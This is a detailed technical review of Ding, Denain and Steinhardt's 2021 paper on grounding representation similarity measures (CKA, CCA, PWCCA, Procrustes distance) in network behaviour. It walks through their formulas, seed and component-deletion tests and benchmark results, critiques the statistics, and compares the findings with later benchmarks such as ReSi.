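# Testing representation similarity measures against network behaviour: Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021)

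## The similarity measures, and two simple tests that rank them differently

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. Representation similarity measures are formulas that take the activations of two layers, from the same network or different ones, and return one number for how similar the layers are. Researchers use them to track how a network changes during training, study the effects of extra width or depth, and compare networks trained in different ways. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists these uses along with studies of robustness and distillation (training one network to imitate another).

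The measures often disagree, even on basic questions such as whether two networks end up with similar representations when they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained image classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Their measure gave distances well above zero in the later layers, and they concluded that the networks had found quite diverse solutions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 but used a different measure, and found that layers matched up almost perfectly across seeds.

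In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ask which similarity measure to believe. They posted the paper from the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2021 and revised it that November. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference lists it as *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. They treat a measure as a kind of statistical test that sorts pairs of representations into "essentially the same" and "importantly different". A good test has sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that matter, and specificity, meaning that it does not respond to changes that don't. The question still matters because the measures they examined are still in use. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes one of them, CKA, as among the most widely used, and *RL's Razor*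 (2025), on why online reinforcement learning makes models forget less, gives its formula in an appendix.

### The formulas

A layer with *p* neurons, given *n* inputs to the network, is represented by a matrix *A* with one row per neuron and one column per input. A second layer, which may have a different number of neurons, gives a matrix *B* on the same *n* inputs. Before comparing the matrices, one centres each by subtracting every neuron's mean over the inputs, then scales it by dividing by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared entries of each matrix then add up to 1.

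Ding and colleagues mix two matrix layouts, which could cause errors in code based on the paper. They put neurons in rows, but they describe subtracting the mean from each column and print the Procrustes formula with *A*ᵀ*B*, where their layout needs *AB*ᵀ. Both would be correct with neurons in columns, the convention Kornblith and colleagues use. The formulas below keep neurons in rows.

**Linear CKA**, or centered kernel alignment, starts from a table of similarities between inputs. For each layer one computes the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an *n* × *n* table, and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each as one long vector. An algebraic identity lets one skip the tables and work with products between neurons:

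$$d_{\text{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot b_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(b_i\cdot b_j)^2}}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the row of *A* for neuron *i*, *bⱼ* is the row of *B* for neuron *j*, and the dot is the inner product. The distance runs from 0 to 1. "Linear" means that the similarity of two inputs is scored by their plain inner product. Kornblith and colleagues report that a common alternative, the RBF kernel, gave much the same results in most of their experiments.

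**Mean CCA** comes from canonical correlation analysis. One looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in *A* and a weighted sum of the neurons in *B* whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Call that correlation ρ₁. Then one looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there is a correlation for each of the *p* neurons in *A*. The distance is one minus their average:

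$$d_{\text{CCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$$

**PWCCA**, the projection-weighted version, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues introduced it after noticing that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state went on changing long after the network's performance had settled. They read those directions as noise, which a plain average counts as heavily as everything else. Their weights depend on how much of the original activity each direction accounts for:

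$$d_{\text{PWCCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sum_j |h_i\cdot a_j|}{\sum_k \sum_j |h_k\cdot a_j|}$$

Here *hᵢ* is the *i*-th weighted sum found in *A*, rescaled to unit length, and *aⱼ* is again the row for neuron *j*. The weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. Because the weights come from *A* alone, swapping the two layers can change the result.

**Procrustes distance** compares the two matrices directly. One rotates *A* until it lies as close to *B* as it can, and measures the squared difference that remains:

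$$d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|B - RA\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|AB^\top\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For scaled representations, the distance lies between 0 and 2. Klabunde and colleagues define the measure as the square root of this quantity, which affects the geometry but not any ranking of distances. The measure had attracted little attention. Ding and colleagues point out that Morcos and colleagues do not mention it and that Kornblith and colleagues discuss it only in an appendix.

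### What each measure ignores, and why people disagree about it

Each formula gives the same value after certain changes to a layer, and most of the disagreement over which measure to use is about which changes those should be. CKA and Procrustes distance stay the same when a layer's activations are rotated, where "rotation" includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. Because of the scaling step, neither changes when the whole layer is multiplied by a constant. Mean CCA stays the same under a much broader set of changes, namely any invertible linear map. One can stretch some directions of activity a thousandfold and shrink others without changing the distance, as long as nothing collapses to zero.

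Invertible linear maps leave the correlations in PWCCA unchanged but can change its weights. In the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, PWCCA is not strictly invariant to linear maps, or even to rotations. When all the correlations equal 1, however, the weights make no difference and the distance is 0.

Morcos and colleagues thought a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps of a layer's activations, because the activations typically pass through a linear map before the next layer anyway. If one multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the network computes exactly what it did before, so there is no functional difference for the measure to detect.

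Kornblith and colleagues had two replies. One is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps returns the same value for every representation of full rank. This is because, with that many neurons, some invertible matrix maps any such representation onto any other, so the measure can't distinguish them. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, often have layers that wide. Using more inputs would avoid the problem, but sometimes this would take more than the whole training set.

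The other reply is that the size of a direction matters during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so size affects what the network learns next. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar large principal components, which are the directions in activation space that carry the most variation. If sizes recur across networks, a measure that ignores them loses information. Both arguments seem sound as far as they go. The first is about what a finished network computes and the second is about how it learned to compute it, but neither establishes how much a small direction should count.

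### An example with three directions

Suppose layer *A* has three neurons with uncorrelated activity, which carry 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of its variance. Its singular values are the square roots of those shares: 0.894, 0.316 and 0.316.

First, delete the two small directions and rescale what is left, so that *B* has a single direction with singular value 1. For CKA the top of the fraction is 0.8 and the bottom is √(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.812. The similarity is 0.985 and the distance about 0.015. For Procrustes the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.894, or 0.21. For CCA the large direction has a perfect partner and the other two have none, so the correlations are 1, 0 and 0, and the mean CCA distance is 0.67. PWCCA weights those correlations by 0.894, 0.316 and 0.316, which brings the distance down to 0.41. (That figure depends on the one-neuron-per-direction assumption. Neurons that mixed the directions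 would give other weights.)

If we start again from *A*, keep all three directions and give each a variance of one third, the change is an invertible linear map, so every correlation is 1.

| Measure | Two small directions deleted | All three kept, variances equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (0 to 1) | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| Procrustes (0 to 2) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0 |
| Mean CCA (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0 |

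The CKA distance is about nineteen times larger for the second change, even though a linear classifier could still draw every distinction it could before. The first change removes two of the three directions but produces only a small CKA distance. The CCA measures behave in the opposite way, and Procrustes distance is nearly the same for both changes.

Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with cases like this one, where two layers have the same directions but differ in the size of each. The Procrustes distance then reduces to the sum of squared differences between singular values. CKA depends on products of *squared* singular values, so the largest directions dominate it, while CCA does not depend on size.

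When the only change is deleting directions, the mean CCA distance is the fraction of directions deleted, however little variance they had. The Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√*V*, where *V* is the share of the variance that remains. The CKA distance is 1 − √*Q*, where *Q* is the same share computed with each direction's variance squared, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance counts for a hundredth as much. In the example, *V* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.97. PWCCA's weights grow roughly with the square root of a direction's variance, which puts it between mean CCA and Procrustes. These differences are much larger in a real layer, where a few components carry most of the variance and hundreds carry very little.

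### Changing only the seed

The first test is for specificity. Networks that differ only in their random seed give highly correlated predictions on data like their training data, so it seems reasonable to expect a small distance between their corresponding layers.

Ding and colleagues ran the test on BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each, using sentences from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took five pairs of models pretrained from different seeds. For every layer of the first model in a pair, they computed the distance to every layer of both models, then averaged over the pairs. They judged the distances between seeds against the distances between layers of one network, because changing the seed ought to matter less than moving several layers up or down.

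PWCCA is more sensitive to the random seed than to layer depth. It places layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from *any* layer of its own network, including the first and last. CKA does better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance falls in between and distinguishes layers once they are four or five apart. Drawing on the example above, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that PWCCA behaves this way because CCA may give too much weight to small, unimportant components. A new seed changes these components most, while layers within one network tend to pass them along intact.

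The test descends from a check that Kornblith and colleagues devised. They trained ten convolutional networks from different seeds and used each measure to match every layer of one network to the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer in the same position. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% (about chance) and mean CCA 1.4%. People often cite this result in favour of CKA, but fewer mention the appendix, where Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on Transformers, the architecture BERT uses, and every measure passed. They read the activations at four places in the layer. Depending on the place, PWCCA was right in 87% to 96% of cases and linear CKA in 74% to 96%, and PWCCA scored higher at three of the four.

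That result is compatible with PWCCA's failure on BERT because the two tests compare different distances. Kornblith and colleagues compared only distances between networks. If a new seed adds about the same amount to all of those distances, the right layer is still the nearest one and the measure passes. Ding and colleagues compared distances between networks with distances within a single network, so the same added amount is enough to make the measure fail. A measure can therefore do well on one test of specificity to the seed and badly on another.

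### Deleting principal components

The second test is for sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a layer of a pretrained BERT base model one at a time, starting with the smallest. To measure the effect, they tracked probing accuracy, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on the representation. The classifier labelled the sentiment of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. It reached 80% with the last layer intact.

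The distances have different scales, so Ding, Denain and Steinhardt set a separate threshold for each measure, using the distance it gives between models trained from different seeds. A change counts as detectable once the distance between the full layer and the cut-down one exceeds that threshold.

On the last layer, PWCCA crossed its threshold when about 55% of the components had been deleted and probing accuracy had fallen to 75%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. CKA did so at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, more than halfway down to chance. That leaves about 23 of the 768 components, which does not quite match the top 10 mentioned in the paper's introduction. The deletion formulas suggest this order, since CKA discounts small directions most heavily.

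This sensitivity test also partly measures specificity, because a measure that gives small distances between seeds has a lower threshold to exceed. That should have helped CKA, at least if its relative steadiness across seeds at layer 7 carries over to the last layer, but CKA still came last. PWCCA, which gives large distances between seeds, should have been at a disadvantage. The choice of threshold therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though a different threshold would give different percentages.

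A more serious weakness is that the test does not penalise a measure for responding too early. A measure that crossed its threshold after the loss of a few components that no classifier used would score very well. Ding and colleagues ask that a distance be large by the time accuracy has dropped "substantially", but they do not say how large a drop that is. It is not obvious that a measure should respond by the time accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, or that responding at 70% is too late.

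The two tests rank the measures in opposite orders. On the seed test, CKA comes first, Procrustes distance second and PWCCA last, and the deletion test reverses this order. Both tests rest on intuitions that most people in the field would accept, so a researcher could recommend either CKA or PWCCA, with experimental support, depending on which test they started from. Ding and colleagues call the failures worrying but do not treat them as final, and they warn against relying on intuition when researchers have so much freedom in choosing their criteria. They also concede that the intuitions need refining, since some differences between seeds do change what a network can do. They therefore measured those differences in ability and scored each similarity measure by how well its distances track them.

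## Scoring a measure against behaviour: the procedure and its results

Ding and colleagues score a similarity measure in five steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some chosen way, such as their random seed, their layer or the number of principal components deleted.
2. Choose a functionality, which assigns each representation a number. In all of the paper's experiments this is an accuracy, either of a probe trained on the representation or of the whole network on unusual data.
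3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. For every other representation, compute the distance to the reference and the accuracy gap, meaning how far its accuracy falls short of the reference's.
5. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

Suppose four representations fall short of the reference by 1, 2, 5 and 9 percentage points, and a measure puts them at distances 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. In order of gap they rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and in order of distance they rank 1, 3, 2, 4. Spearman's rho depends on the differences *δ* between the two ranks of each item:

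$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.80$$

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Four items make six pairs, of which five are in the same order on both lists and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both methods use only the order of the items, so they can compare measures with different scales.

As worded in the paper, the loop in step 4 runs over the whole set, including the reference. The reference's gap and distance are both 0, so its two ranks match under any measure. Including it in the example would raise rho from 0.80 to 0.90. In a set of a hundred, it barely affects a high score but adds about 0.03 to a score that would otherwise be zero, and some of the scores below are that small.

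The paper's code repository, *sim metric*, includes precomputed distances and accuracy gaps. To score a new measure, a user can add it as a function, list its name in each experiment and rerun the scripts.

### Why the best model is the reference

No representation is more accurate than the reference, so ordering the gaps from smallest to largest is the same as ordering the accuracies from best to worst. A high score therefore means that representations further from the reference tend to be less accurate.

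This would not work with a weak reference, because weak models can get different questions wrong. If two models are each right 60% of the time, there could be up to 80% of questions where one is right and the other is wrong. Their accuracy gap would still be zero, so a measure that correctly placed them far apart would score worse for doing so. Two models with 95% accuracy can differ in this way on at most 10% of questions, which limits the problem.

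This argument requires the best model to be good, but in some of the experiments it isn't. In one, the best model scores 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The result also depends on a single reference network. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) use a variant that correlates similarity with the accuracy gap over pairs of models. This avoids relying on one reference but again includes pairs of weak models.

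Ding and colleagues look for measures that correlate fairly well with many functionalities, rather than for a correlation of 1 with any single functionality. A distance should reflect every important difference between two representations, while a functionality measures only one. For example, two layers could be equally good for judging sentiment but very different for judging grammar, and a measure that tracked sentiment accuracy perfectly would miss the difference in grammar. There is therefore no pass mark, and a score is mainly useful for comparing measures on the same benchmark.

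### The four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues ran the procedure on language models from the BERT family and on ResNet-14, a small convolutional image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Spearman's rho. If a row covers several layers "separately", the value is the average of the layers' individual scores.

| What varies | Networks and layers | Functionality | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
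|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer depth, pretraining seed | 10 BERT base, 12 layers pooled | Probe: QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| | same | Probe: SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 2. Components deleted, pretraining seed | 10 BERT base, layers 8–12 separately | Probe: SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed | 100 BERT base, 12 layers separately | OOD: HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
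| 4. Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 100 BERT medium, 8 layers separately | OOD: Antonymy | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| | same | OOD: Numerical | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| 1. Layer depth, training seed (vision) | 5 ResNet-14, 14 layers pooled | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| | same | Probe: SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| 4. Training seed (vision) | 100 ResNet-14, 14 layers separately | OOD: CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

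The CIFAR-10C figures come from the paper's appendix because the summary table in the main text puts the right numbers in the wrong columns, so CKA's rho appears as 0.041. With the correction, CKA averages 0.312 over the three vision rows instead of the printed 0.307, compared with 0.303 for Procrustes.

**Layer depth.** The first benchmark quantifies the seed test. The probes classify sentiment, as in the deletion test (SST-2), or predict whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Their accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so a measure that is more sensitive to seeds than to layers should score badly. PWCCA scores worst, as it did in the seed test. On the image networks, the probes classify objects (CIFAR-100) and house numbers (SVHN). PWCCA has no score there because measures of its kind break down when layers have more neurons than there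 are inputs. In both vision rows, CKA is slightly ahead of Procrustes distance by rho but behind by Kendall's tau. I would not draw a conclusion from a gap that small.

**Component deletion.** For each of ten BERT models, Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of a layer, ranging from intact to a single remaining component, and pooled the resulting 140 representations. All three distances grow with every deletion, so each measure would correctly order the versions of a single model by their distance from the intact layer. The scores differ because the test ranks versions from all ten models together. CKA barely responds to most deletions, so differences between seeds can easily change its ordering. In the last layer, CKA scores 0.766, Procrustes 0.932 and PWCCA 0.955.

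**The challenge set.** For the fourth benchmark, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned ten pretrained BERT medium models (8 layers of 512 neurons) ten times each on MNLI, a sentence-inference dataset. The functionalities were accuracy on tests from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* generated these tests' sentence pairs automatically to probe particular weaknesses. The Antonymy test swaps a word for its opposite, so a model has to label loving the Cinderella story and hating it as a contradiction. The Numerical test changes quantities, so a model has to infer, for example, that if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750. Guessing among the three labels gives 33% accuracy.

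The image version uses CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to CIFAR-10 pictures. The hundred ResNets have nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures, averaging 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their accuracy varies more on corrupted ones. The distances correlate only weakly with this variation. For some corruptions the correlation has the wrong sign, reaching −0.225 for Procrustes distance under contrast changes.

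Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. The accuracies may vary less here than on HANS, or it may be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at once. The second reason can't explain the image results, since those networks had only one round of training. A weak reference network could also contribute. Under Gaussian noise, even the best ResNet classifies only about 40% of the images correctly, so equally inaccurate networks can make very different errors.

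### What the HANS benchmark showed

The third benchmark uses models from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT a hundred times on MNLI, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The models behave similarly on ordinary MNLI sentences. Their accuracies all fall between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agree on 93.1% of labels on average.

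McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the part that Ding and colleagues use, the second sentence is made of words from the first but does not follow from it. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for instance, does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets every one of these pairs wrong. The models' accuracy on this part ranged from 5% to 55%.

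Ding and colleagues computed their distances using only ordinary MNLI sentences. The distances still correlate with accuracy on HANS, at 0.551 for Procrustes, 0.462 for CKA and 0.568 for PWCCA. So activations on ordinary sentences contain some information about how a model will handle unusual ones, even when its accuracy on ordinary sentences does not.

This corrects the first intuitive test, because a measure deserves credit for some of its response to a new seed. The correction is limited because the intuitive test compared models with different *pretraining* seeds, whereas all hundred HANS models share one pretrained BERT. When Ding and colleagues varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in the challenge set, the correlations were much weaker.

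The result also does not give a way to forecast OOD accuracy without OOD data. The distances can be computed without HANS sentences, but they are measured from the model with the best HANS accuracy, which can only be identified by testing the models on HANS. A practitioner with only the hundred models and some MNLI sentences could tell which models were far apart, but not which were more accurate on HANS.

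The scores also depend heavily on the layer. CKA has the highest score of the three in layers 6 and 7 (0.641 and 0.658), then falls to 0.192 in layer 12, where PWCCA scores 0.574. CKA's lower average comes mostly from the last five layers. The measures would look about equally good in a test of only the middle layers, but CKA would look nearly useless for this purpose if only the final layer were tested.

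### How much the statistics support

"Statistical testing" in the paper's title is mainly an analogy. Ding and colleagues borrow the ideas of sensitivity and specificity, but their procedure produces a correlation, with no null hypothesis or error rate. Because the correlation combines sensitivity and specificity, a low score could mean that a measure missed changes that affected behaviour or that it responded to changes that didn't.

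Ordinary significance tests on these correlations are mostly invalid because the data points are not independent. The 120 representations in the layer benchmark come from ten pretraining runs, so if one run is far from the reference, its twelve layers are all likely to shift together. Standard p-values are calculated as if those layers were twelve independent observations. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate uncertainty only for HANS, where every model has its own fine-tuning seed.

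For HANS, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 100 models with replacement from the original 100, took the best model in the draw as the reference, recomputed the correlations and recorded the differences between measures. They repeated this 2,000 times for each layer and called a difference significant if the middle 95% of these differences excluded zero. Choosing a new reference for each draw is sensible because the best of the original models is missing from about 37% of draws, so the intervals partly account for the luck of having that model as the reference.

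Ding and colleagues conclude that PWCCA beats Procrustes distance and Procrustes distance beats CKA, with significant differences "for most choices of layer depth". Their appendix puts the full ordering in layers 8 to 12 and describes earlier layers as mixed. The intervals they print are weaker than that:

| Layers | What the 95% intervals for rho support |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | No difference between any two measures; every interval reaches zero |
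| 8 | Procrustes and PWCCA both beat CKA; no clear difference between those two |
| 9–12 | PWCCA beats Procrustes, which beats CKA (in layer 10 the lower bound for PWCCA over Procrustes rounds to 0.0) |

The full order therefore holds in four of the twelve layers, and CKA's disadvantage holds in five. All the models share one pretrained BERT, so the bootstrap also can't show whether the order would hold with a different pretraining run.

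Ding and colleagues resampled models but not sentences, so their analysis also leaves out variation from the choice of inputs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show in *The MultiBERTs* how much this can matter. They pretrained BERT 25 times and compared two ways of reducing gender bias. Resampling both the pretraining seeds and the test items gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which most researchers would report as a clear effect. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare brain recordings through pairwise distances, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) proposes resampling subjects and experimental conditions together.

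A possible remedy for the challenge set, based on the method of Sellam and colleagues, is to resample whole pretraining runs, keeping each run's ten fine-tuned models together. Their proof covers averages such as accuracy but not rank correlations with a chosen reference, so one would have to check that it also holds for such correlations. With only ten pretraining runs, the confidence intervals would probably be wide.

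In the introduction, Ding and colleagues describe the challenge set as one where no measure does statistically better than chance. That is fair for the Numerical test, where only 4 of the 24 printed p-values (three measures at eight layers) are below 0.05, and allowing for the shared seeds would tend to raise them. On Antonymy, 18 of the 24 are below 0.05. A test that allowed for the shared seeds might raise those above 0.05 too, but the paper doesn't include one, so it would be more accurate to call the Antonymy results weak and of unknown significance.

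The decision to feature PWCCA also looks doubtful. The main text leaves out mean CCA on the ground that PWCCA performs "far better". That is true on component deletion, where PWCCA averages 0.870 and mean CCA 0.753. But on HANS, mean CCA does better in each of the last four layers (0.609 against 0.574 in layer 12), and its average over all twelve layers, 0.581, is higher than that of any measure in the main table. Mean CCA also beats PWCCA on layer depth, with 0.849 on QNLI and 0.857 on SST-2, but I'd put less weight on those figures because their p-values are given as 1.0, which is impossible for correlations that high unless something has the wrong sign.

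The paper counts 30,480 examples in its benchmarks, but these reuse a little over 300 networks. The hundred ResNets supply 26,600 of the examples, because each network is counted once for every combination of 14 layers and 19 corruptions. These make up 87% of the total and all belong to one row of the results, in which both measures score close to zero.

Averaged over the six language rows, the scores are 0.580 for Procrustes distance, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance more for its consistency than for its average. The table supports this, as Procrustes distance comes first or second in every language row, while CKA and PWCCA each come last at least twice. Its lead in the average is much less robust, since removing the component-deletion row reduces the margin over CKA from 0.023 to 0.005.

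## Whether the verdicts hold for other models, and what the test can miss

The 2021 ranking comes from two sizes of BERT and one small image classifier, and Procrustes distance's lead came mostly from a single benchmark. Klabunde and colleagues made a much broader comparison in ReSi, which has six tests, 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets covering language, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

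### No measure leads everywhere

Across all six tests, CKA ranks first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Procrustes distance never ranks first in these three areas, but it is always in the top half. Jaccard similarity, which Ding and colleagues did not test, ranks first on images. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each of the two layers, then divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours found. These results give reasonable support to the 2021 case for Procrustes distance as a consistent choice, but little support for calling it the best.

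ReSi's design differs from that of the 2021 test. Klabunde and colleagues train ten networks per architecture and dataset and compare all 45 pairs, without a reference model. They use only the last hidden layer, except in a test of layer order. CKA did worst in the last layer of the HANS models but ranks first in ReSi's language ranking, so the choice of layer can't fully explain its poor result on HANS.

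Only two of the six tests use behaviour as the ground truth. Three others use groups of networks that ought to differ because of how they were trained. In the random-label test, one group of five networks is trained on correct labels and other groups are trained on partly or wholly random ones. A measure scores 1 if every pair within a group is more similar than every pair from different groups. The shortcut test plants a clue to the label in the training data and varies how reliable the clue is, and the augmentation test varies how much the training inputs are distorted. The sixth, the layer test, checks whether similarity falls with distance between layers of one network, and is scored by rank correlation.

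| Test | Network | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | BERT | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | BERT | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | BERT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The BERT models classify sentiment (SST-2) and the ResNets classify pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs fall within a group, so a measure that scored pairs at random would get about 0.29 on the random-label and shortcut tests. For BERT, PWCCA scores at chance on both tests, although it orders the layers perfectly. That fits the 2021 seed test, where PWCCA gave small distances within a network and large ones between networks. The pattern reverses on ResNet-18,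 so a measure's apparent weakness may depend on the architecture as well as the measure.

Grouping networks by their training assumes that different training produces different representations. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups differed in accuracy and dropped groups that overlapped, but they concede that they cannot fully control what a network learns. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Measuring the Measures*, where they tested how well each measure separated 35 vision models into six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised Transformers. Their main score, d-prime, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of those similarities.

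Procrustes alignment came third of the four measures, with a score of 3.03. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two layers' tables of dissimilarities between inputs, scored 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons, scored 3.59, and plain linear regression from one layer to the other scored 2.02. Wu and colleagues did not test CKA. They acknowledge that the grouping is based on human intuition and that models from different families sometimes converge, in which case a measure that detected the convergence would score lower.

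### What an accuracy gap hides

Networks with similar accuracy can still err on different inputs, which is why Ding and colleagues measured differences from the best model. ReSi also compares individual outputs, using two measures. Disagreement is the share of inputs to which two networks assign different labels. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities they give to all the labels, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

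For BERT on SST-2, the result seems to depend heavily on the choice of ground truth. Procrustes distance has a correlation of −0.14 with accuracy gaps and 0.40 with output divergence. For CKA, the correlations are −0.06 and 0.48. Someone who tested only against accuracy would conclude that both measures were useless here.

However, the contrast doesn't generalise. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reprints ReSi's language results alongside its own. The table below gives both measures for BERT, ALBERT (a BERT variant that shares weights across layers) and SmolLM2, a newer text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters.

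| Dataset | Model | Accuracy gap: Procrustes | Accuracy gap: CKA | Divergence: Procrustes | Divergence: CKA | Disagreement: Procrustes | Disagreement: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| | ALBERT | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| | SmolLM2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| MNLI | BERT | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
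| | ALBERT | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.57 |
| | SmolLM2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

For ALBERT on SST-2, CKA tracks accuracy gaps much better than it tracks divergence. On MNLI, the two ways of comparing outputs produce very different results for the same networks. Output differences are still the better ground truth in principle, because they exist for every pair and don't require a reference model, but switching to them does not reliably raise the scores.

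Differences in pretraining may have affected these results. Klabunde and colleagues started each BERT model from a different pretraining run, whereas all the ALBERT models share one pretrained network, as do all the SmolLM2 models. On SST-2, both measures track accuracy only for the models with shared pretraining. This fits Ding and colleagues' suggestion, made about the challenge set, that variation in pretraining is hard to account for. But the support is weak at best, because the MNLI rows don't show this pattern.

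Noise is another likely reason for the swings. Networks trained by the same recipe have similar accuracies, so with ten of them the order of the gaps may depend on a few test items. The 45 pairs are also far from independent, since every network appears in nine of them, so a Mantel test would be safer than ordinary p-values. It repeatedly shuffles the networks' names in one of the two tables of pairwise values, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

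Whichever output score is used, the test also has a limit, because a network's outputs depend on its final classifier as well as on the representation that feeds it. Two networks could have identical last-layer representations and still disagree because their classifiers differ. The test would then penalize a similarity measure for correctly rating the representations as identical. Training a new probe on each representation, as in the 2021 layer benchmark, avoids this problem, but it measures what a probe can learn from a representation instead of what the network does with it.

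### Scaling and other settings

Two of ReSi's 24 measures are Procrustes distances that differ only in one preprocessing step. Both centre the activations, but only one also scales them, as Ding and colleagues do. For GraphSAGE, a graph network, on a dataset of Flickr images, the scaled version correlates with output divergence at 0.63 and the unscaled version at −0.18. For BERT on SST-2, the unscaled version is better on the same test (0.49 against 0.40) and much better at separating the random-label groups (0.86 against 0.49).

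Scaling discards the overall size of a layer's activations. That size is useful information if networks trained on random labels have larger or smaller activations than the rest, but it is noise if it varies for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Whether to scale therefore depends on the networks being compared, so a tester should run the test with and without scaling and state which version produced the headline figure.

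ReSi also includes an angular version of the scaled distance. It is an increasing function of that distance, so it ranks pairs identically, and the two versions' scores match almost everywhere. If two measures related in this way score differently, the cause is probably a bug.

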